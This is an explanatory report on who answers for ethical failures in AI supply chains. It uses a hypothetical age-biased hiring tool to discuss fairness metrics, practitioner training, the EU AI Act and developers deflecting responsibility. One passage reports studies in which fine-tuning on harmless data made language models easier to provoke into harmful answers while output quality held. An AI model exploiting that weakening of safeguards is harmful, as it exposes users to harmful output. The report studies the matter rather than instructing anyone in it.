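Most of the younger managers qualified recently, so they pass both screens. Most of the older managers qualified long ago, and the older applicants with recent qualifications are mainly career changers who have never managed anyone. Both vendors' test results are correct, yet a younger applicant is four times as likely to get through.

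Researchers have proved general versions of this result. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) showed that fair stages do not always produce a fair hiring process, and identified conditions under which they do. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) found that a careful designer can sometimes build a fair system from parts that seem unfair. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) showed that there is no limit to how unfair a process can become, even with only two stages, and that simple audits can miss the unfairness. To guarantee fairness, the designers of one stage must take account of the others, which is hard for vendors who may not know that they share a customer.

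Customising a model can also invalidate earlier tests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two open-weight language models became easier to provoke into harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmless material, such as mathematics problems and computer code. According to *SPQR* (2025), the quality of a model's output can hold steady or improve while its safety declines. A vendor that checked only whether its tool ranked CVs better would miss this decline.

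A builder's efforts at fairness also do not simply carry over to the vendor's product. In their second case study, Hopkins and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. They treated each picture's background as a stand-in for a protected trait like race or sex, because water birds appeared more often against water and a model could learn to rely on that. They trained upstream models with a penalty for unfairness, then fine-tuned them with a second penalty that represented the downstream firm's own aims. Varying the strength of both penalties and using three definitions of fairness produced over 10,000 models.

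The stronger the upstream penalty, the more accuracy the downstream firm had to give up for a given level of fairness. The upstream firm's choice of fairness definition also affected the available trade-offs more than the downstream firm's choice did. The mathematical analysis shows that a downstream firm can undo an upstream fairness constraint, but doing so makes its other goals harder to meet. In the hiring example, a builder that had equalised results for men and women might unintentionally make it harder for the vendor to equalise them by age. The vendor would then answer to its customers for a shortfall that the builder's reasonable decision had partly caused.

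The size of this effect in real products is uncertain. Telling birds apart is much simpler than ranking CVs, and the fine-tuning changed only the final layer of each model, according to the longer version of the paper, also called *AI Supply Chains* (2025). A vendor that could retrain more of the model might have more freedom. Hopkins and colleagues also warn builders not to treat the result as a reason to ignore fairness, because ignoring it has downstream effects too.

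Test results can also become outdated. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, and found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of language models and varied with the wording of the instructions. When a builder updates the model behind its API, a vendor's earlier bias test may no longer apply to the tool its customers are using.

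### When one firm does everything

If dividing the work among firms causes the problem, it should shrink when one company does all the work. A large employer, for example, might train a model on its own hiring records and use it to rank applicants. The employer could trace a pattern of rejections back to the records, test the tool with the cut-off its recruiters use, explain the whole system, and retrain the model. No supplier could refuse it access or change the model without warning. Rejected applicants would also know which organisation to hold to account.

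They may still not learn who inside the company was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 15 academic papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, including engineers and legal experts. In the interviews, they found 23 passages about responsibility becoming diluted within an organisation and 24 about dilution between organisations. In the papers, they found 25 and 24. They caution that these counts do not show how common each problem is, but the experts did not see diluted responsibility as peculiar to supply chains. The experts also described developers who hand a system over to others, and people who are formally responsible for a system but have no authority to intervene.

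The large employer could have the same problems. Its data team might know about the skewed records while its personnel department sees the rejections, and neither might tell the other. Two screens built by different teams can also combine just as unfairly as two bought from different vendors. But its senior managers can order the teams to share information and test the screens together, and they can be held responsible for the failure if they don't.

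Even when one company is in charge, the right people may not answer for a failure. In the fatal Arizona crash, Uber was testing its own self-driving system, but only the safety driver bore criminal liability. And few companies do everything themselves. As Cobbe and colleagues point out, even the large AI companies that own their data centres often pay outside firms to clean and label their data.

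## Do the people who build AI know how to prevent ethical failures, and does training help?

A company that controlled every stage of an AI system could still discriminate if none of its staff knew how to test for discrimination. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what such staff know. It reviews 161 studies of practitioners, the people who build or manage AI systems for a living. Practitioners have become more aware of ethical problems since 2019, but more than 120 of the studies report that even people assigned to responsible AI work, such as fairness testing and impact assessment, often lack the expertise or training to do it well.

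### What 161 studies found

Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers, published between 2018 and August 2025, based on interviews, surveys or other studies of people in industry. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computing and other databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They left out papers that only proposed a tool and studies that covered only academics or public-sector developers.

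Most of the evidence comes from what practitioners say about their own work. Of the papers, 106 use interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 use surveys, with an average of about 200. Only three papers report observing and questioning people as they worked, and only two report controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field firsthand but are partly assessing their own work.

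In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed that their work raised no ethical issues. Those who tested for fairness often did so after a public incident or because one colleague pushed for it. Studies since 2023 more often describe regular testing, specialised jobs and the use of free toolkits that calculate fairness metrics, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360.

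Most comparisons over time use different people at each point, so some of the change may come from who took part. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

Practitioners' awareness of ethical issues depends partly on the law where they work. Europeans often told researchers they had learned about these issues through the EU's data protection law, and Australians mentioned their government's AI ethics principles. Privacy ranked first in all four papers that compared practitioners' concerns. An engineer with that background might delete birth dates from hiring records to protect privacy and assume she had also dealt with age discrimination.

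### What the missing skill looks like

Toolkits make fairness measures easy to calculate, but practitioners often do not know how the measures differ. In interview studies from 2021 to 2025, people who wanted to use the toolkits confused disparate impact with equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares how often members of two groups pass, while equal opportunity compares this only among the people who ought to pass. In a 2022 study, participants tried to remove sex bias by deleting or ignoring the column that recorded sex. A 2023 study found that many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair.

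In the hiring example, suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a job. The vendor's engineer has deleted the birth dates from the training records, and this time the graduation years as well. But 80 of the older applicants and 20 of the younger ones list an office program that went off sale years ago. Past recruiters tended to pass over such CVs, so the tool has learned to rank them lower. Its top 50 includes 40 of the 100 CVs that don't mention the program and 10 of the 100 that do. If age makes no other difference, 34 younger applicants get through (32 of the 80 who don't list the program and 2 of the 20 who do), but only 16 older ones (8 of the 20 who don't list it and 8 of the 80 who do).

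Deleting the dates has also hidden the problem, because the engineer can't compare the two groups without knowing who belongs to which. To test for age bias, she has to keep the ages, ideally in a separate file that the tool can't access.

Suppose she recovers the ages and adjusts the tool until 25 people from each group get through. The tool is now fair by the disparate impact measure. But the older applicants have more experience, and 75 of them are well qualified, compared with 50 younger applicants. The table assumes that everyone who gets through is well qualified.

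| Version of the tool | Younger applicants who pass | Older applicants who pass | Chance for a well-qualified younger applicant | Chance for a well-qualified older applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates deleted | 34 | 16 | 68% | 21% |
| Equal pass rates | 25 | 25 | 50% | 33% |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 30 | 40% | 40% |

With equal pass rates, a well-qualified older applicant still has a worse chance than a well-qualified younger one. Equal opportunity removes that difference but lets through more older people than younger ones. With just fifty places, the tool could satisfy both measures only by choosing about eight younger applicants who are not well qualified over younger applicants who are.

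The measure the vendor should use depends on discrimination law and on what the employer owes its applicants. Mathematics can't settle the choice, so the engineer needs to discuss it with a lawyer and the customer. If she doesn't know that the measures differ, she may see equal pass rates, report that the tool is fair and never have that discussion.

Practitioners also misread charts meant to explain a model. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to the result. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists trusted such charts without fully understanding them, and explained away the model's suspicious behaviour. Several studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same. A chart for the hiring tool would show no weight for age, because the tool has no age field, and might show a lot for the discontinued program. The engineer could easily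 conclude that the tool ignores age and prefers applicants with up-to-date skills.

Generative AI makes these judgements harder. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which practitioners struggled to define a fair output when a model can produce almost any text and it is unclear which groups the text affects. If the vendor's tool wrote a paragraph about each applicant instead of ranking them, there would be no pass rates to compare, and someone would have to decide whether calling an applicant "seasoned" or "set in his ways" counted against him.

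No single employee is likely to have all the necessary skills. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023) draws on 79 advertisements for responsible AI jobs and interviews with 14 people who held such jobs. It identifies seven occupations, including data scientists who test models for fairness, policy analysts who interpret the law and managers who fit the work into product development. These specialists also have to understand one another. According to Deng and colleagues, engineers often cannot explain the results of a fairness test to managers, and legal and compliance staff struggle to turn a policy into instructions that engineers can follow.

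An AI supply chain also spreads these skills across companies. Data workers often have no training in spotting unfairness in the material they label, and few ways to report any they find. Designers who build on another company's model often don't understand what it can do. In the hiring example, the vendor might miss the problem with the discontinued program even with an excellent statistician, because only someone who knew how the original recruiters had worked would think to look for it.

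### What practitioners say they lack

Surveys give some idea of how common the gap is, although none of those described here tested anyone's skill. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, asked 99 people in 20 countries to rate a list of possible obstacles to ethical AI between September 2021 and April 2022. The most widely recognised obstacle was a lack of ethical knowledge (81.8%), ahead of a lack of legal frameworks (69.7%) and of monitoring bodies (68.7%). Yet 77% said their own organisations considered ethics in their AI work or had policies on it. Legal practitioners were the largest professional group in the sample, at 29%, so the 81.8% figure partly reflects lawyers' opinions of an industry they do not work in.

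A 2026 survey by Evans and Maris for the EU-funded project AIOLIA asked about specific tasks. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) reports that respondents' confidence was uneven and that they had particular difficulty turning ethical requirements into design decisions. They wanted practical exercises, realistic cases and concrete tools. This fits the hiring example, where the engineer knows the tool should not discriminate but needs to know what to do about it.

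Training is far from universal, even among experienced people. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (September 2026) surveyed 121 software professionals in 26 countries, 96 of whom described their experience with AI as considerable or extensive. Of the 121, 62 said their employer had given them formal training in responsible AI use, 55 had received none and 4 were unsure. The question was about using AI responsibly, so a course on what not to paste into a chatbot would presumably count. The share trained to test a hiring tool for bias could be much smaller.

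Self-reports are a poor guide to skill, because people can only report a gap they have noticed. The engineer who deleted the birth dates would probably have said in a survey that she knew how to prevent age bias. People can also overstate their ignorance, for instance if they want their employer to pay for a course. And the figure of 120 papers out of 161 measures how often researchers have found the problem, not what proportion of practitioners have it.

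The samples are also narrow. Only 9 of the 161 papers had participants from Asia, while 62 had participants from the UK or the rest of Europe. The US dominates, but the review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Most of the studies do not focus on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings about missing expertise apply to companies that build large general-purpose models. The evidence therefore applies more clearly to the hiring vendor than to the model builder.

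The gap exists partly because practitioners rarely need a qualification. Doctors must complete long training and can lose their licences. In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) point out that software engineers generally need no licence, and that their professional associations cannot stop them from working. A job applicant therefore has no reason to assume that whoever built the tool ranking the applications ever studied discrimination.

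### Does training change what people do?

Giving developers a code of ethics is the cheapest remedy. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company valued strong ethical standards. The others read that its culture was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and saw a short version of the code. All of them then decided what to do in 11 situations, mostly drawn from developers' own accounts, that involved issues such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers.

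The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. This held when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

The result does not show that codes are useless. Both groups had read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. In some situations, almost everyone already agreed. Only one of the 63 students, for example, chose to copy company code to a personal drive to work on at home. The groups were also too small to reveal modest effects. In a situation about the duty to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 59% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results in other fields are mixed, and several studies found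 fewer unethical decisions when people had a code.

A real scandal may be more memorable. One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen case, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, and the other students were significantly more willing to do so. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teachers could link developers' decisions to cases in the news. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already be more cautious.

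Another experiment tried to change how programmers saw their role. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, randomly gave 263 programmers in the United States one of two short texts. One said that leading experts agree a programmer's job is both technical and ethical. The other said that the job is mainly technical and that other teams, companies and governments are responsible for fairness. The programmers then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they intended to correct bias against groups such as women, black people and people with disabilities.

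| Programmers | After reading that fairness is others' job | After reading that it is also theirs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| More accepting of inequality between groups | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Less accepting of inequality between groups | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The text made a difference only among programmers who were relatively accepting of inequality between social groups. This is encouraging, because a company would most need to persuade those programmers. But no one read a neutral text, so the technical text may have discouraged people rather than the ethical one motivating them. The programmers also stated their intentions within minutes of reading what experts supposedly believed, and no one checked whether they later corrected any bias.

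The text about ethical duties also raised programmers' belief that people in their profession can correct bias, from 4.66 to 5.18, although it didn't teach them how. A company that judges a course by asking staff how capable they feel afterwards could therefore give a good score to a course that taught no skills. The company would learn more by testing whether staff can find the problem in a biased dataset.

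Longer courses aim to teach such skills, but the evidence for them is weaker still. Yuan, Vanea and colleagues (2020), in *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers*, describe a four-year doctoral programme in health data science at Oxford. Students take three lecture courses on data governance, ethics and responsible research, and must assess the ethical impact of each project. The evidence that this works consists of reflections by two students, both co-authors of the paper. One realised that a researcher could expose patients' data by accidentally publishing a password along with code. The other learned that ethical questions, unlike the problem of making a model more accurate, may have no best answer. Yuan, Vanea and colleagues say it is too early to tell whether the graduates will behave more responsibly.

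Prégent and Grinbaum have designed a much shorter, three-hour session that teaches four skills in order. In a 90-minute exercise, small groups identify the ethical issues in a realistic case, match them to requirements such as privacy or fairness, and choose practical measures from a long list. They can choose at most eight, so they have to set priorities. If time allows, they then look for conflicts between the requirements. In the hiring example, a group might notice that the records favour younger applicants, classify this as discrimination, and propose testing pass rates by age. This test would conflict with privacy, because it requires the vendor to hold applicants' ages.

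This sequence would help with the difficulty Evans and Maris found in turning a requirement into a design decision. It is less likely to prevent the technical mistakes, because the trainers assume that participants already know some AI ethics, and three hours leave little time to explain why two measures of fairness can disagree. A group could sensibly choose "test for bias" as one of its eight measures even if no member knew how to do it.

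Between April and October 2026, the two researchers piloted the framework in eleven sessions with 432 people. Only one session, with 15 participants, was for working AI researchers and engineers. More than half of the 432 were engineering students at one event in France. The trainers did not measure what anyone learned, but they observed informally that technical experts tended to focus on one technical problem and overlook others, while lawyers thought first of privacy and discrimination. This supports training the vendor's engineers and lawyers together, since each group is likely to notice what the other misses.

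Many practitioners learn from colleagues instead. Deng et al. cite a 2024 study by Madaio et al. in which people picked up responsible AI skills through mentors, peers and informal groups at work. A colleague can point out the discontinued program while the engineer is looking at the CVs, which a general course cannot do. Another study found that fairness testing had become habitual for some developers, especially where their employers supported them in learning the toolkits. But learning from colleagues requires someone who already knows the answer. Large technology companies can often provide that person, while a small vendor may have only the engineer herself, with little time or money for outside help.

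Toolkits could provide some of the training. Several papers in the review propose that toolkits explain what each measure assumes and when it is suitable, at the moment someone uses it. In the hiring example, a warning that equal pass rates can hide unequal chances for qualified people would reach the engineer when she needed it, at almost no cost to the vendor.

These studies give little evidence that training prevents ethical failures, mainly because hardly anyone has tested it. The case for technical training is that some mistakes are factual, such as believing that deleting a column from a dataset removes bias, and a teacher can correct them with an example. It is much less certain that a code of ethics or a lecture can change the behaviour of people who already know better.

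### The EU's duty to train staff

The EU's 2024 AI Act made training a legal matter. Article 4, which took effect in February 2025, required providers and deployers of AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate or use the systems for them, had sufficient "AI literacy". This means the skills and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to recognise the harm it can do. EU law defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the hiring example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The data provider has no such duty if it only sells records, although its staff are best placed to know that the records are skewed.

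Article 4 required companies to take account of what their staff already knew, how they would use the system and whom it would affect, but it did not prescribe a course, test or certificate. For the employer's recruiters, sufficient literacy might mean knowing that the tool has already hidden most applicants from them and that its ranking can be biased. The vendor's engineer ought to know much more, but a company could plausibly read "literacy" as a basic grasp of AI and give everyone the same short online course.

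In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that Article 4 should no longer oblige companies to train their staff, as part of a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The Commission and the member states would encourage training instead. That would spare small firms the work of proving that a vaguely defined level of literacy was "sufficient". It would also remove one of the few arguments an untrained engineer could use to persuade a reluctant manager to provide a course. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often win support for responsible AI work by pointing to legal risk, and that companies have hired staff and written policies merely because they expected regulation. They recommend that rules require or reward training and specialised roles, because companies without skilled staff may produce the required documents and change nothing else.

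## Do developers think ethical failures are theirs to answer for?

When researchers ask developers about ethics, most say it matters, but many name another person or company that should deal with it. An engineer who knows how to test a hiring tool for age bias may still not do it if she thinks it is someone else's job.

In its annual survey, Stack Overflow (2018), a question-and-answer website for programmers, asked who is ultimately most responsible for code that accomplishes something unethical. Verbeek-Mast's *The Reasonable Developer* reports that 57.5% of respondents chose upper management, 22.8% the person who came up with the idea, and only 19.7% the developer who wrote the code. Yet 79.6% said that developers have an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code. The survey also asked who is primarily responsible for considering the ramifications of AI. Computer Weekly's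 *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society* reports that 47.8% chose the people who create it and about a quarter chose a regulator.

These answers are compatible. Many developers seem to accept a duty to think about harm beforehand, but expect their bosses to take most of the blame if it happens. The question about blame offered only three answers, none of them a supplier or a customer, so the survey cannot show how developers would divide responsibility along an AI supply chain.

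Developers also say they would refuse unethical work. The technology publisher Packt reports that 58.5% of the Stack Overflow respondents would not write unethical code if asked, and in a 2019 survey by the programming site CodinGame, 79% said they would refuse. But few ethical failures begin with such a request. At the hiring vendor, for example, the engineer's manager tells her to finish a ranking tool by March and never asks her to discriminate against older people.

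### Modularity and distance from the user

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people working on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The interviewees included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with over 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors. They readily acknowledged that AI can do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was someone else's job, usually at another point in the supply chain.

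Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that people working on one part don't need to know how the others work. To use the language model, the vendor's engineer needs to know only how to send a CV to the builder's API and the format of the reply. The builder can rewrite everything behind the API without breaking her program. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s because it lets many people work on a large system at the same time and can make errors easier to repair.

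The same habit can hide an ethical problem. The engineer can connect her program to the model without asking what text the builder trained it on. According to Widder and Nafus, developers extend the principle from code to people, and come to see the people a system affects as another part that someone else will handle.

Widder and Nafus draw their interviewees' picture of the supply chain as a triangle, with general tools that have almost unlimited uses at the wide top. Further down, the range of uses narrows as developers adapt the tools to a particular purpose. The interviewees believed that their control over the consequences grew as the range of uses narrowed.

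An academic researcher near the top of the supply chain had developed a general method for optimising machine-learning models. Asked whether any use of it worried him, he answered "nothing that would concern me", apart from the ways people can abuse machine learning in general. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He did not know how he could stop the harm, because he had not made the gun.

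An engineer in the middle of the supply chain was building demonstrations of machine translation from open-source components. He did not think it was his job to correct biased translations, because the demonstrations were meant to show off speed and accuracy and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He would not take full responsibility for the underlying framework either, because other people had written it. He said the final responsibility "lies at the client's side".

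At the bottom of the supply chain, a technical lead was building virtual-reality software for defence companies. He knew that his firm could choose its customers, and he worried that faults in the software would damage the firm's reputation. But he was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users, and thought he should not be part of those conversations. Working close to where the product was used made its harms easier for him to see, but it did not make him want to deal with them himself.

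The triangle shows what the interviewees believed, and they were partly right. A hiring vendor can foresee age discrimination more easily than the builder of a general language model. But developers further up have more control than the pipe-maker comparison suggests, because they can make a harm less likely even when they cannot prevent it. One team in the study removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face detector, which finds faces in a picture, into a system that identifies people. Customers could still train such a system themselves, but it would take more work.

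### Leaving it to clients and users

Developers also pass responsibility to the people who commission their work. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, a third each from companies, the public sector and universities. Their projects ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. The practitioners said that the law, their employers and their clients set the limits of what they built, and that users and the machines determined what happened afterwards. They accepted some responsibility for the stage in between, when they turned other people's aims into working software.

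Under this division, nobody takes responsibility for some decisions. One practitioner said of ethical choices, "ultimately, it's up to the client". Another said accountability never came up with clients because they did not understand the technology well enough to ask. In the hiring example, the engineer trains the tool to predict interview invitations, although the employer wants the best applicants. The employer does not know she made this choice, and she considers the tool's purpose the employer's responsibility.

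The practitioners also relied on the law and on their employers' good intentions. One said that an organisation first asks whether something is legal, and that ethics is "nice to think about". Another called their company highly ethical and said its motto guided its work, but could not remember what the motto stood for. Still, several worried about unintended effects, and one admitted that designers often make trade-offs without understanding what these mean for other people.

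Developers often expect users to catch mistakes. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices did not take it into account. They had taken some precautions, such as testing their systems or removing unpredictable functions, but felt that users were ultimately responsible for how they acted on the results.

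The same developers believed that users would gain little from technical details about the systems. One said that paper-mill workers did not need to know how the software advising them worked. Vakkuri and colleagues point out the tension between these beliefs, since people who do not understand a system will struggle to judge its advice. A recruiter who sees only the hiring tool's top fifty names would find this even harder.

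Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Implementing Ethics in AI*, found a similar pattern in eight interviews about three healthcare projects in Finland. One team was developing a speech-recognition tool that could affect how doctors diagnose memory illnesses. Its developers thought it was enough to leave responsibility with the user, and stressed that the tool did not make the formal diagnosis. On another project, an analyst working on a tool to detect social marginalisation accepted that it might misdirect public money or lead a school to do something useless, "but no one is going to die because of it".

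Yet these developers felt responsible for errors in their code and had established ways of preventing them. Some also worried about the wider effects of their systems but had no method for dealing with those. People may find it easier to accept a duty when they know how to carry it out, or the profession may have developed methods for the problems it already cared about.

Everyone in the supply chain can reasonably assume that someone else will check a hiring tool for age bias, and as a result no one does. The model builder's engineer may expect the vendor to test for it, because the vendor knows what the tool is for. The vendor may expect the employer to watch the results, because only the employer has real applicants. The employer's recruiters may assume that nobody would sell a hiring tool without testing it.

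### What has changed since

All these interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and company practice has changed since then. Fairness tests and specialised jobs are now more common, so six developers at five companies would probably not all say today that they had no ethical practices. But Deng and colleagues, who reviewed the 161 studies of practitioners, cite recent work in which it was unclear who was responsible for documenting an AI system's risks.

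How developers talk about responsibility has changed less. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Participants most often blamed the data for harms such as bias. One, who sold AI customer-service tools, said people build "bits on bits on bits", so no one fully understands the process or is accountable for all of it. Others thought developers were responsible because only they know how a system works, and one developer insisted that his colleagues could not close their eyes and say "data in, data out".

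Blaming the data names a cause but not anyone who should answer for it. In the hiring example, people chose to sell the skewed records and to train a tool on them.

Participants were just as reluctant to decide between conflicting goals, such as fairness and accuracy. Anthis and colleagues report that participants consistently left these decisions to other people and institutions. One participant in a senior AI policy role said that his group would describe the competing goals and let others choose. But another participant persuaded a government not to automate decisions about university scholarships, even though his company stood to get the work.

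*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports the most recent interviews, held between October 2025 and February 2026 with 14 people who develop, study or oversee AI systems used against human trafficking. Most people in this field are committed to fighting exploitation, so indifference is less likely to explain what they leave undone. Even so, one technology developer argued, much as the pipe-maker did, that ethics is up to the "applicator", because the creator of a technology never knows how people will apply it.

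Other participants had designed their products with possible harms in mind. One organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. Its designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot requires no account, does not collect IP addresses and has a quick-exit button. Another team decided not to collect workers' photographs because they could put the workers at risk, even though frontline staff wanted to use them to tell apart people with similar names.

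Both teams knew who would use their product and in what circumstances. This fits the idea that developers take more responsibility when they work close to a particular use. The sample is too small and specialised to show how common such care is, but it does show that developers do not always leave harm for somebody else to deal with.

### Do they not care, or can they not act?

Developers who do nothing about a harm may care little about it, or they may care but lack the time, the authority to change the product, or any reward for trying. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found some people who wanted to act but could not, and others who passed the matter on. One participant was building a tool to detect forced labour at sea and thought that doing so responsibly meant spending time with the people it would affect. The fellowship that paid for the tool's development provided no money, contacts or mandate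 for this, and the participant eventually lost motivation.

Many people report such obstacles. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The teams that do it are often severely understaffed and particularly lack designers, policy specialists and people who work with users. Companies tend to assign engineers and data scientists to the main product first, leaving few for fairness testing. Some specialists also have little job security, and many studies describe burnout.

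Responsible AI staff also often have to work within schedules and budgets that product teams have set, so they can check only for obvious bias. Managers frequently resist fuller tests that would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners fear that their work is turning into box-ticking, and some say colleagues avoid it in favour of projects with more resources.

Start-ups find it even harder. In a 2021 study by Crockett and others, people in small businesses understood why they should test their models for bias, but had little capacity to do so while trying to stay in business. The hiring vendor might have one engineer and enough money for six months. If she spends a month testing the tool for age bias, the company may lose its first customer to a competitor that skipped the test.

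One developer told Widder and Nafus, "I don't have time allocated during my normal week" to think about responsible AI. A researcher who regularly talked to customers thought he should help fill in his company's ethics assessments, but the company normally left them to engineers. Other teams gave contractors the paperwork, including the model card, a short document that describes a model's uses, tests and limits. Developers learn from such arrangements which work their employer values.

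Developers may also have little say in important decisions. One interviewee learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished staff could have taken part. *Tech workers' perspectives on ethical issues in AI development*, a study of a major AI company in 2020 and 2021, notes that tech workers rarely get to explain how they understand ethical AI. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite earlier research which found that even within a development team, some people are freer to criticise than others.

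Developers without authority sometimes resist quietly, so a lack of formal objections does not show that they don't care. A prospective client asked one interviewee's team for what it called "object tracking". The interviewee watched the client's videos, saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried that the software would count them as idle whenever they took a break. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept giving it low priority until the client withdrew.

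Some developers also seem indifferent to ethical concerns. In several studies of practitioners in Asia reviewed by Deng and colleagues, some technically trained people were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI, often because their organisations valued innovation more. Some of Widder and Nafus's interviewees saw ethical discussion as a threat to growth, and one warned that raising ethics with every customer would drive them away.

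But developers who show no interest in ethics at work may still care about it. One developer of a general-purpose framework found it hard to answer when people outside work asked whether his AI was helping to kill people with drones. Another wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what purpose. Both could see the possible harm clearly once they stopped thinking of themselves only as engineers.

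Some people do not notice a problem. Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked an investigator whether using demographic indicators to find trafficking could lead to racial profiling. The investigator neither defended nor rejected the practice and apologised for having nothing more to say, but spoke fluently about victims the authorities had missed. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that people learn from their profession to recognise some harms more readily than others. More time would not help such a person unless someone else raised the question.

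### How to tell the difference

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what developers would do if their circumstances changed.

| Change at the hiring vendor | If the engineers do not care | If they care but cannot act |
|---|---|---|
| They get two extra weeks that they may spend on bias testing or new features | They build new features | They test for bias |
| Any engineer may delay a launch over a serious bias problem | They seldom use the power | They use it when a test goes badly |
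| They can report problems without giving their names | Few new reports arrive | Reports increase |

A large company could try this as an experiment by giving the extra time or authority to half its teams, chosen at random, and comparing how many tests the two groups ran and how many problems they fixed. The engineers would also need to know how to run the tests, or the company might mistake a missing skill for a lack of interest.

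Rewards would be a less informative test. If the company paid a bonus for bias testing, engineers who did not care about discrimination might do it for the money. Deng and colleagues report that some employers now count good documentation towards staff performance targets, and that this has kept people working on it. Teams have also put more effort into explaining their models after customers asked for explanations. These cases show that incentives can change behaviour, but they do not show what people cared about beforehand.

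Interviews alone cannot show whether developers feel responsible for ethical failures, because those who do and those who don't can give the same answer. A developer who never cared about age bias can say he had no time to test for it because that sounds better, while one who fought for a test and lost may say testing was not her job because that is easier than criticising her manager to a stranger. People who agree to be interviewed about ethics may also care about it more than their colleagues do. Do-Ngoc and Carmel acknowledge that they studied how people explain and justify their work and did not observe the work itself.

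Experiments on developers have so far only partly avoided this problem. McNamara and colleagues tested the effect of a code of ethics by asking developers what they would do in imagined situations, where they risked nothing by being honest with a customer. Records of real work would reveal more. A researcher could check a company's software logs for whether anyone ran a fairness test, and its messages for whether an engineer asked for more time and who refused. The researcher could then interview the same people and compare their accounts with the records.

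Even good evidence might not produce a single answer, because a developer who feels responsible can later lose interest. The participant who could not consult the people affected by the forced-labour tool began with a clear sense of duty and ended with little motivation. Someone who met that person a year later might have seen only an uninterested developer.

The testimony suggests that lack of time and authority is a common problem, especially among people whose job is responsible AI. That problem explains less about developers such as the one who left ethics to the "applicator". He believed the duty belonged to someone else, and did not say that he was too busy or that a manager had overruled him. More time would not change his view, but it might change if a customer refused to buy an untested product, or if a contract or law made his company responsible for the testing.

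## What can the suppliers of data be held to?

Even a conscientious engineer at the hiring vendor has to work with records that someone else gathered, and those records may already be faulty. The data provider may have collected CVs only from companies willing to sell them. It may have thrown out CVs with missing years, which would exclude many people who took career breaks. The records also reflect the recruiters' bias against older applicants. The applicants sent their CVs to an employer to get a job, and may never have agreed to have them sold.

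The vendor's usual accuracy test would not catch this. The vendor would train the tool on nine-tenths of the records and check how well it predicts the outcomes in the rest. But the same recruiters made those decisions too, so a tool that copies their preference for younger people scores better than one that does not. The fault may stay hidden until employers use the tool and someone compares the results for older and younger applicants.

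### Data cascades

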